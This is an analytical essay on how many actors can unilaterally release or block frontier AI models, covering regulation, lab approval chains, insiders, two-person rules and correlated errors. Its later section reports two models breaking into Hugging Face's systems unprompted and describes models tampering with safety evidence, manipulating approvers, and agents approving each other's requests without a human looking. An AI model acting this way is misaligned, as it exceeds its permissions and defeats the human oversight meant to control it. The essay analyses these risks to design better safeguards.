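State laws do not fill the gap. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He wants the federal government to require independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

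*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress that would create such a power. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and public release, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These powers could reduce the counts for training and internal research, which the June export controls barely affected. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time every developer on the list might have caught up with today's best model.

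### European and Chinese rules, and suppliers

The European Union's AI Act mainly constrains developers after they release a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse. Developers do not need approval before they launch, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A company willing to give up European customers could also ignore the Commission.

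Under interim Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they exclude internal research and arguably the publication of weights for users abroad. Chinese officials could presumably still stop a domestic company informally, so DeepSeek and Moonshot AI may have less freedom than their place on the list suggests.

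Suppliers can also refuse to cooperate. A laboratory that rents its chips needs a cloud company's cooperation for every large training run, but one company's refusal stops the run only if the laboratory cannot find another source of chips. Some developers, such as Google, have their own data centres. Chipmakers have more influence over future training runs than over present ones, because a developer keeps the chips it has already bought. The US government has used this influence against Chinese developers by restricting sales of advanced chips. None of these suppliers could prevent a company from publishing weights it already holds, which takes little more than an internet connection.

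### Many companies with few unilateral decision points

If outsiders can veto what developers do, there can be many developers but few that can act alone. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four ways to limit American companies without merging them. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers and could not lawfully train more capable ones.

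The other three proposals would let development continue. The government could require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research. They could still train new models alone with the remaining 5%, but more slowly. Or the government could let companies automate their internal AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

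The fourth proposal is a limit on risk, which AI Futures considers the best option if governments can carry it out well. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Averaging removes the bias towards the most optimistic assessor. But AI Futures concedes that a government could use such judgments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a limit on computing power would apply to all companies equally.

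AI Futures' *AI 2040* extends the idea to the whole world. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI much more capable than people. Companies make all their AI research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leading developers. Governments monitor how companies use their chips and enforce common limits, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

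By the counting procedure, Plan A raises the number of developers able to train a frontier model from three to dozens and, if the monitoring works, cuts to zero the number able to exceed the agreed limits without permission. Critics object to its ban on open-weight models because people and small companies use them to keep their data private. Publishing all research makes any given capability spread faster, so the plan depends on governments knowing where nearly all the advanced chips are.

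Critics have also objected that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments about what is safe. That procedure would determine how many governments could act alone. If either Washington or Beijing could authorise a more dangerous training run for its own companies, each could act alone, and the unilateralist's curse would reappear between governments. If both had to agree, each would have only a veto. Defenders of the plan reply that even without fixed procedures, public research and mutual vulnerability would be a great improvement on the present race.

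That vulnerability could let either the United States or China cripple both economies without anyone else's consent. Under what AI Futures calls mutually assured compute destruction, each could destroy the other's AI computing power but would lose its own in return. Critics point out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may well disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, so a government might strike by mistake. It might also strike because it thought its own economy depended less on AI chips than the other's.

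### What one Western project would leave out

A single Western project would have the most effect at the frontier. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged, the number of developers able to train a model beyond the present frontier would fall from three to one.

Merging the three leaders would do much less to stop the publication of weights as capable as today's best. Other companies could keep training models weaker than the merged project's, and within a year those models might match today's best. The merger would therefore cut the list only from eleven developers to nine. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 85.0% to 78.9%. Even if the merged project never published anything by mistake, the chance from the other eight companies would be 74.9%. Merging all nine Western developers on the list would leave three developers and lower the chance to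 40.4%. Each additional Chinese developer would raise that chance.

The merger could, however, slow Chinese developers' efforts to catch up. AI Futures argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have less capable models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. A single project that sold little access to its best models and guarded its research well might have a similar effect. That would delay the growth of the list but not stop it, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

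A merger also would not recall model weights that are already public. Far more people can already alter and share those models on their own than a merger of laboratories could affect, and their number will grow with each new model that a Chinese developer publishes.

Secret developers are the hardest to count. A government or a wealthy company could train a model in secret, and a thief could publish stolen weights without being able to train a model. A secret project at the frontier would need so many chips and so much electricity that other governments would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. But as methods improve and chips get cheaper, a project to match today's capabilities would need less of both each year, making it easier to hide.

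## Release points and veto points inside a single project

The counts of developers leave out the approvals inside each developer. If the leading laboratories merged, most of the important decisions would happen inside one organisation, and the number of people who could act alone would depend on its rules and on who could get around them.

### How to map an organisation

Mapping an organisation starts with choosing one act, such as publishing a particular model's weights. The next step is to find every group of people who could together make it happen, but not if any one of them dropped out. A group with only one member is a unilateral decision point.

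The map should also show the smallest groups that can block the act. In the earlier example, the project's director, safety board and government representative must all agree to publish, so any one of them can block publication. If approval requires k votes out of n, any n − k + 1 members can block an act. On a committee of five that requires four votes, for example, any two members can block.

Blocking an act is harder when there is more than one way to carry it out, because a blocking group must include at least one member of every group that could do so. Suppose an engineer in the same project can copy the weights and post them online alone. The director can then no longer prevent publication by refusing, and the smallest blocking groups have two members, the engineer and any one of the three officials.

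A map of a project's release and veto points has to cover physical access as well as formal authority. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a way to get them out of the building can publish them. Formal approval is needed only if the people who control the files insist on it. The map also has to include anyone who can replace the people with vetoes. A chief executive who needs a safety officer's consent, but can replace the officer with someone more agreeable, can act alone after a short delay.

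### A government project with a board

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes internal controls for a project in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. It takes no position on whether the government should do this.

Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project at four checkpoints: before pre-training, before post-training (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), before the project uses a model internally, and before it gives a model access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

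Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the board or the supermajority, but suggests appointing members the way the US appoints members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board has up to five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. With five members and a two-thirds rule, approving a training run would take four votes, so any two members could block it. If the party limit also applied, no party could approve a run by itself.

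None of the four checkpoints covers public release. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others, partly so that the board does not become too powerful. The board could order a halt to deployment, but nobody would need its consent to publish weights. The project's leaders or the President would presumably decide, perhaps alone. A project with strict rules for training could therefore still have a release point for publishing weights, which nobody can undo.

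Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could trigger a halt, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The employee might have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The President could also order a halt alone.

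To halt a run, the President and the employees would all have to go through one designated member of staff, the "point of contact". The President could not stop a run remotely because the data centres would, for security, have no connection to outside networks. The point of contact is a veto point over every emergency stop, because the run would continue if that person refused or was unreachable. Hastings-Woodhouse would rotate the job among senior staff and keep whoever held it away from the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Giving a second person the same power would also help, since a halt would then fail only if both refused or were unreachable.

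An employee might also halt a run to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting employees only request a halt, but worries that reviewing the request would take too long if an AI system were improving itself within hours. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than about an hour limits the damage from a false alarm.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, restarting training would take more people than stopping it, because resuming after a pause would require a supermajority. A three-to-two board vote to resume would not be enough. But the longer a pause lasts, the more senior the approval it would need, and it is unclear whether the two members who voted against resuming could provide that approval. The project would need to settle this before an emergency.

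### An international project with weighted votes

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, but gives them so that others can criticise them.

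Votes would depend on shares in the project. The US would hold 52% and the other eight founding members 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could invest but not vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US, with 52% of the votes, could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes. The US could block these alone too, because everyone else's 48% is less than two thirds, but it would need almost 15 percentage points more to pass one.

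Much therefore depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* has a longer list, which adds the choice of company and amendments to the treaty. The list doesn't include starting a training run or letting a member country train its own model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations. By default, both would need only a simple majority, so the US could apparently approve its own training run. But the project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes, and a country training its own model would have to let inspectors check that it was not giving the model the ability to automate AI research.

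The proposal's summary and the draft treaty differ on what a major decision requires. In the summary, at least two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) must also agree, so any four of them could block the release of weights, however few votes they had. The treaty text omits this condition. Under the treaty, even all eight founding members other than the US could not block a release by themselves, because together they hold 15% of the votes and would need more than a third. The US could get the extra votes it needed from other shareholders.

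Omitting the founding-member condition would matter even more if the count excluded shares without votes. Suppose companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought 12 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the 10 points reserved for countries outside the project also carried no votes. The US would then have 52 of the remaining 78 points, exactly two thirds, and could release weights on its own. MacAskill presumably does not intend this, since the summary gives the US 52% of the votes as well as of the shares. Restoring the condition would prevent it in any case.

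MacAskill also wants technical safeguards in case the US breaks the agreement, for example by seizing the data centres once AGI exists. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member one part of the decryption key. Six of the nine members would have to cooperate to decrypt the weights.

One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which treats the secret as a number. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose constant term was the secret, and give each founding member a different point on it. Any six members could reconstruct the polynomial and recover the secret, because six points determine a polynomial of degree five. Five members would learn nothing about the secret, since their points would fit a curve for every possible value. The secret would probably be the key for decrypting the weights, because the weights are enormous.

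This method counts countries rather than votes, so the US could not decrypt the weights alone, but six other founding members could decrypt them without the US if they had a copy of the encrypted files. The US would therefore have a formal veto over releasing the weights but no technical one.

Splitting the key protects the weights only while in storage. A data centre has to decrypt them to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Whoever controlled those machines might be able to copy the weights while the model was running. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory, which would make this harder.

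As a further safeguard, the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use them alone, any one of the nine governments could shut down the project. At the 15.9% error rate used earlier, there would be a 78.9% chance that at least one of nine independent governments would shut down a project that deserved to continue. That might be acceptable if the project could start again, but not if the switches destroyed the chips. MacAskill doubts that the US would accept the switches. Lukas Finnveden suggests instead that each founding member own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share.

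### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Existing laboratories have much simpler approval chains. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts write a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and ask colleagues to criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect some of the directors.

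Going ahead therefore takes two people, and presumably either can block it. But the officer's veto may be weak, because the policy has no rule about who appoints or can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the veto depends on the chief executive's reluctance to do so. Forcing a decision through would still be hard to hide, because at least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report violations of the policy to an executive who does not work under the officer.

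Under the current policy, the board and the Trust must also approve the report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. More people therefore have to agree when Anthropic justifies a risky step by pointing to its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version of the policy, describes this approval as extra oversight for special cases. The current policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. It may well be the chief executive and the officer, whose power the rule is supposed to limit.

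A single project with no close rivals could rarely make that argument. If it copied Anthropic's policy, it would need the board's approval less often than Anthropic does. Anthropic has also committed to demanding stronger evidence of safety when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but the same two people would normally decide whether the evidence was strong enough.

At OpenAI, one person may be able to approve a release. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees recommends what safeguards a model needs, and leadership approves or rejects its recommendations. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that leadership makes the final decision. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, defined leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. The *Frontier Governance Framework*,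 from May 2026, still refers readers to the older framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

OpenAI's board can intervene after the chief executive has decided. ETV Bharat reported in 2023 that the board had kept the right to reverse safety decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the board and its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. At about the same time, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Altman left the committee, where he had helped to oversee his own decisions, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

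The power to reverse a decision is weaker than the power to block it beforehand. If the chief executive approved publishing the weights and an employee uploaded them that afternoon, reversing the decision the next day would be too late.

The table shows who could act if everyone followed the rules.

| Organisation and act | Smallest group able to go ahead | Smallest group able to block |
|---|---|---|
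| Government project with a five-member board, starting a training run | Four board members | Two board members |
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary decision | The US | The US |
| Intelsat for AGI, releasing weights (rules in the summary) | The US, at least five other founding members, and enough votes to make two thirds | The US, or any four founding members |
| Anthropic, deploying a model in the ordinary case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them |
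| OpenAI, deploying a model | Chief executive, or a delegate | Chief executive, or the board if it hears in time |

### A decision that lasted five days

A veto is effective if its holder exercises it independently and others obey it; otherwise it is only nominal. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to fire Sam Altman as CEO, but he was reinstated within days after most employees threatened to leave.

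On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of its six members made the decision; the other two were Altman and Brockman. Formally, they had the authority to do so because a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, the board controlled the non-profit, and neither the investors nor the employees had a vote.

Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. One signer was Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

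OpenAI's directors exercised independent judgment in removing the chief executive, but they could not make their decision last. A map based on the company's legal documents would have shown that four directors had this power, but not that most of the staff, with Microsoft's help, could reverse the decision.

This is not direct evidence about vetoes over dangerous models. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded that the dismissal had not resulted from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they would soon have a chance to sell some of their shares at a high price. They might have accepted a less drastic decision, such as delaying a model by a month.

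A board also cannot veto something it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a former OpenAI researcher described the new board's function as pretending to oversee the company, although some current employees disagreed. Harris and Harris recommend that a national project's overseers talk directly and constantly to its researchers, so they don't depend on its leaders for information.

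A consolidated project might have a stronger board. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had the money and chips for them to continue their work there. If a country had only one frontier project, its staff would have nowhere similar to go, so they would find it harder to overturn the board's decisions. But they would also lose their best way of resisting a leader who was abusing power.

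### Insiders at xAI and Los Alamos

Official approval chains leave out anyone who can act without approval. In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.

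Something similar had happened in February, when Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

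The public evidence that individuals acted alone comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming them. If the company's account is right, its review process was a veto in name only, because one person could get around it. In both cases xAI could simply change the instructions back.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a single secret project can have the same weakness. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at its Los Alamos laboratory: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. The army guarded the site and censored the mail, but Fuchs and Hall, who did not know about each other, both passed on details of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists closely copied its design for their first bomb in 1949.

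Hall was 19 when he approached the Soviets, and later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. He is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, because he acted on his own view of what was good for the world while almost all his colleagues kept the secret.

The four known spies at Los Alamos were a small fraction of the thousands of people who worked there, though many of those people never had access to the bomb's design. There may have been more spies, since historians did not publicly identify one of the four, Seborer, until 2019, more than 70 years after he left. An AI project might likewise not know how many release points it has.

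Model weights are easier to guard than a bomb design in one way, because nobody can memorise them. A project can limit how much data leaves its buildings and look for unusually large transfers. Those measures would do little to protect a new training method, which a researcher could explain to a rival in a conversation.

### Whether a merger reduces the number of insiders

An attacker who wants any sufficiently dangerous model can choose the laboratory with the weakest security, and merging the laboratories would remove that choice. But some exposure grows with total size, and would shrink only if fewer people had access in the merged project than in the separate laboratories combined.

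Suppose five laboratories each have 40 people who could copy the weights of the laboratory's best model, and a merged project keeps all 200 and gives them access to its best model. If all five laboratories already had models capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, 200 people could leak such a model both before and after the merger. But the number able to leak the world's most capable model would rise from 40 to 200. The project could keep that number at 40 by restricting access, but the separate laboratories could restrict access too.

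A single project might also grow. Under MacAskill's proposal, it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen and spread its data centres across the founding members' territory. He concedes that involving more countries could make the project harder to secure.

In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show every regular employee its complete risk reports and promised instead to show them to at least 200, saying that the company was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. The change reduces the number of employees who can leak the most sensitive material, but also the number who can check the reasoning behind a release.

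Hadshar and Davidson, in Forethought's note on a single Western project, think the project's weights would probably be harder to steal because it would have more money for security and more help from the government. But other countries would have a stronger reason to attack it, and might begin before its defences were ready. The government could also provide or require better security at several separate companies. Hadshar and Davidson therefore don't know whether a merger would make theft less likely overall.

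A single project that hired the laboratories' staff would also hire any spies among them, unless it vetted everyone again. Harris and Harris conclude from more than 100 interviews that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, though much of their evidence comes from anonymous sources and is hard to check.

Companies and their critics disagree about how much insiders matter. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard for its most capable models. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone trying to build a biological weapon was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal one. For models that can automate AI research, however, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect itself against malicious employees, including a company's chief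 executive.

### Two-person authorisation

The standard defence against a lone insider is two-person authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve an act separately before anyone can carry it out. American nuclear missile crews work this way, using launch controls that one person cannot operate alone. After Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency's director announced a similar rule for its system administrators. AI laboratories have adopted the idea too. OpenAI uses multi-party approval as one of its controls to protect unreleased model weights.

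If 200 people can each copy a model's weights alone, there are 200 unilateral decision points. If copying requires authorisation from two people, there are none, although any of 19,900 pairs could still copy the weights together. Each pair is much less likely to do so than one person acting alone, because a would-be thief has to find a willing partner and might approach someone who reports the attempt.

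A two-person rule fails if one person can supply both approvals, for example by using a colleague's password. If one administrator of the system that enforces the rule can add approvers or switch off the check in an emergency, that administrator can still act alone. Changes to the system therefore need two people as well. The second person must also examine the request, since someone who approves everything provides only a nominal veto.

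Requiring two people to approve an action makes sense for copying or publishing weights, but usually not for stopping a dangerous training run, where a delay may be worse than a false alarm. The best number of approvals can also depend on how much time there is. Harris and Harris point out that in some circumstances base commanders, not only the President, have had the authority to launch nuclear weapons so that they could respond quickly, although other checks applied to them. They expect a national AI project to need similar exceptions for urgent decisions and recommend keeping these narrow.

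Harris and Harris would extend two-person authorisation to conversations with AI, so that nobody on the project could use a dangerously persuasive model alone. A second person might notice the model manipulating a colleague, unless it persuaded them both.

### AI agents as decision points

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software and other tools, can also take a step that nobody approved. In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, two models broke into Hugging Face's systems although no employee had told them to. Each model was a unilateral decision point for the break-in, in the sense that it could act without anyone's consent.

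OpenAI could partly close this route afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training while it improved its isolation, monitoring and alignment controls. OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The same model can therefore be a decision point in one environment and not in another, depending on what it can access and who is monitoring it.

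An AI agent can be counted as a decision-maker because it can look for a way around whatever is blocking its task. A faulty valve can also cause a disaster without permission, but it cannot do this. Security staff therefore have to treat the agent more like an insider. Anthropic includes AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour it plans to monitor, and warns that models used widely within a company could influence how it trains their successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. A model that did this could, without taking any forbidden step itself, lead every human approver to agree to a dangerous release.

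Agents can also weaken two-person authorisation. An agent that works with an employee's passwords can do whatever those passwords allow. If two employees let agents handle their routine approvals, one agent could make a request and another could approve it without any person looking at it. A project can prevent this by requiring each approver to use a physical key that no agent can operate.

Whether copies of one model count as one decision point depends on the reason for counting. Copies have the same weights, so a flaw in one is normally a flaw in all of them. If one copy wrongly judges a release to be safe, a second copy with the same evidence will probably agree, so its approval adds little protection. For judgments like these, even a thousand copies are close to a single decider, although different instructions or information can make them differ somewhat.

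The number of copies matters much more for unauthorised acts, because each copy may have different access and chance affects what a model does each time it runs. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a forbidden step on each run, independently of its other runs. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one forbidden step is 63%. A project that merged five laboratories and ran as many agents as all of them together would have just as many chances for something to go wrong. If all its agents used one model, they would share that model's flaws, but the project could also fix a flaw everywhere at once.

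## Correlated judgments and the effective number of deciders

The earlier calculations assumed that people make mistakes independently. But people who read the same test results, learned the same methods or asked the same AI model for advice will often be wrong on the same occasions.

### A shared error and a private one

A simple way to model correlation is to split each decider's error into two parts. The shared part affects everyone equally. For example, a safety test that misses a dangerous capability makes a model look safer to everyone who relies on the test. The private part is each decider's own, such as one executive's unusual optimism. If r is the correlation of judgments, the total error of decider i is

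√r × S + √(1 − r) × Eᵢ,

where S is the shared error and Eᵢ the private one. Each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots keep the typical size of the total error at 1 whatever the correlation, so each person still misjudges the bad initiative from earlier (V = −1) 15.9% of the time. The correlation changes only how often their mistakes coincide.

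If the shared error has a particular value s, the remaining errors are independent. The chance that any one decider wrongly favours the initiative is then

p(s) = Φ((V + √r × s) / √(1 − r)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal draw is below x. With r = 0.5, this chance is 7.9% when the shared error is 0, 33.9% when it is 1 and 72.1% when it is 2. Averaging over every possible s, weighted by its probability density φ(s), gives the two results that matter here:

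P(at least one of N acts) = 1 − ∫ (1 − p(s))^N φ(s) ds

P(all k approve) = ∫ p(s)^k φ(s) ds

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five laboratories carries out the bad initiative falls from 57.8% to 41.4%. The chance that three approvers all pass it rises from 0.4% to 3.4%. Nearly all of that 3.4% comes from cases where a large shared error makes the initiative look good to everyone.

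The effective number of deciders is the number of fully independent deciders that would give the same chance of error. It is ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) for release points and ln(P) / ln(p) for veto points, where p is one person's chance of going ahead (15.9%) and P is the group's. At a correlation of 0.5, five laboratories are equivalent to about 3.1 independent laboratories, and three approvers to about 1.8 independent approvers.

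| Correlation | At least one of five acts | Equivalent independent actors | All three approve | Equivalent independent vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 5 | 0.4% | 3 |
| 0.25 | 49.5% | 4.0 | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 3.1 | 3.4% | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 2.3 | 6.5% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1 | 15.9% | 1 |

Correlation has a much larger proportional effect on vetoes than on release points. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the danger from five release points by a little over a quarter but makes three vetoes fail more than eight times as often. It also lowers the chance that at least one of three approvers blocks an equally good initiative (V = +1), from 40.4% to 32.2%.

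In this model, correlation can shrink the safety advantage of one project with several vetoes over several laboratories that can each act alone, but cannot reverse it. If judgments correlate at 0.75 within the project and at 0.25 between laboratories, the bad initiative gets past three approvers 6.5% of the time, while at least one of five laboratories carries it out 49.5% of the time. The two arrangements are equally risky only when everyone always agrees. This comparison assumes that one person decides at each laboratory, though some laboratories have more careful procedures.

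### Why the survey formula gives a different answer

A well-known statistical formula gives the effective size of a correlated sample as N / (1 + (N − 1)r). For five laboratories with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.7. The figure of 3.1 is also correct, but it measures something different.

The survey formula applies to averages, so it is the right one for a committee that pools its members' estimates. If five people's estimates correlate at 0.5, their average is about as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent estimates. Adding people cancels more of their individual errors but leaves the error they share. With a correlation of r, even an unlimited number of people would be equivalent to only 1/r independent estimates, which is two in this case.

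The unilateralist's curse depends on the most optimistic person, and other people's judgments don't average out that person's private error. Each additional actor adds another chance of an unusually large private error. With eleven laboratories and the same correlation, the chance that at least one acts is 55.6%, equivalent to 4.7 independent actors. This is well below the 85.0% for eleven independent laboratories, but the chance keeps rising as more laboratories join. Using the survey formula for release points would therefore make a field with many laboratories look safer than it is.

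### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in machines. A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components meant to back each other up. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed left only one emergency diesel generator working. The plant had many generators, but most were vulnerable to the same flood.

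Reliability engineers often model this by assuming that a fixed fraction of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components at once. If a tenth of each approver's mistakes came from such a shared cause, the chance that all three would pass the bad initiative would be 1.9%, nearly five times the figure for independent approvers. Adding more approvers could not reduce it below 1.6%, the chance that the shared cause would occur.

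The normal model above has no such floor, so it can be too optimistic about large groups. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested this on 67 AI models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a one-factor normal model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. The normal model was accurate for pairs but less so as the group grew. It should therefore work reasonably well for three signatories, but less well for a large board.

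Human checkers add problems that generators do not have. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure. Each extra guard is another insider who might help thieves defeat the other guards. Guards may also work less carefully because they expect others to catch what they miss, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

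In August 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Several people should have checked the missiles before take-off, but nobody noticed the warheads for about a day and a half.

Sagan's argument is a stronger objection to relying on many approvals than correlation alone. The model holds each approver's error rate at 15.9%, so three approvers can never do worse than one. But if each approver relies on the other two to check, the error rate rises, and three careless reviews can be worse than one careful review. A project that adds signatures therefore needs to make each signatory responsible for a specific check.

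### What separate laboratories have in common

Rival laboratories draw on the same small group of people. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. People who change laboratories take their methods and assumptions with them. The laboratories also train their models in broadly the same way, so a technique that hides a model's flaws at one company may hide them at others.

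AI companies also share evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Britain's AI Security Institute have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside testers can catch what a company's own staff miss, which makes the judgments inside that company more independent of one another. But if several companies rely on the same outside test, a flaw in it can mislead all of them.

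Their safety policies follow a similar pattern. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks that would define intolerable levels of risk and explain how they would stay below them. The frameworks still differ in their details. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that OpenAI's called for new tests each time effective computing power (which also counts improvements in training methods) doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A capability that appeared between two of one company's tests might therefore show up in another company's tests.

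The "Pacing the Frontier" statement is evidence that staff at rival companies see some risks alike. Nolan reports that its signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. But their agreement does not show how correlated their errors are, because people also agree when they are all correct. Signatories who share a worry about AI in general might still disagree about whether a particular model is safe to publish.

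### Advice from similar AI models

Laboratories also use AI models to assess other models, and their staff can ask a model to review a safety report. If different companies' models make the same mistakes, the models' advice will push the companies' decisions in the same direction. Researchers have measured the errors of AI models in far more detail than the errors of laboratory executives.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

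Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that resembles a set of release points, because an applicant needs only one firm to offer an interview. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by an AI model it had picked at random. If twenty firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none, about as many as with five or six independent firms.

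AI judges can make the same mistakes as one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. By the survey formula, the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. A unanimous recommendation from several AI reviewers is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

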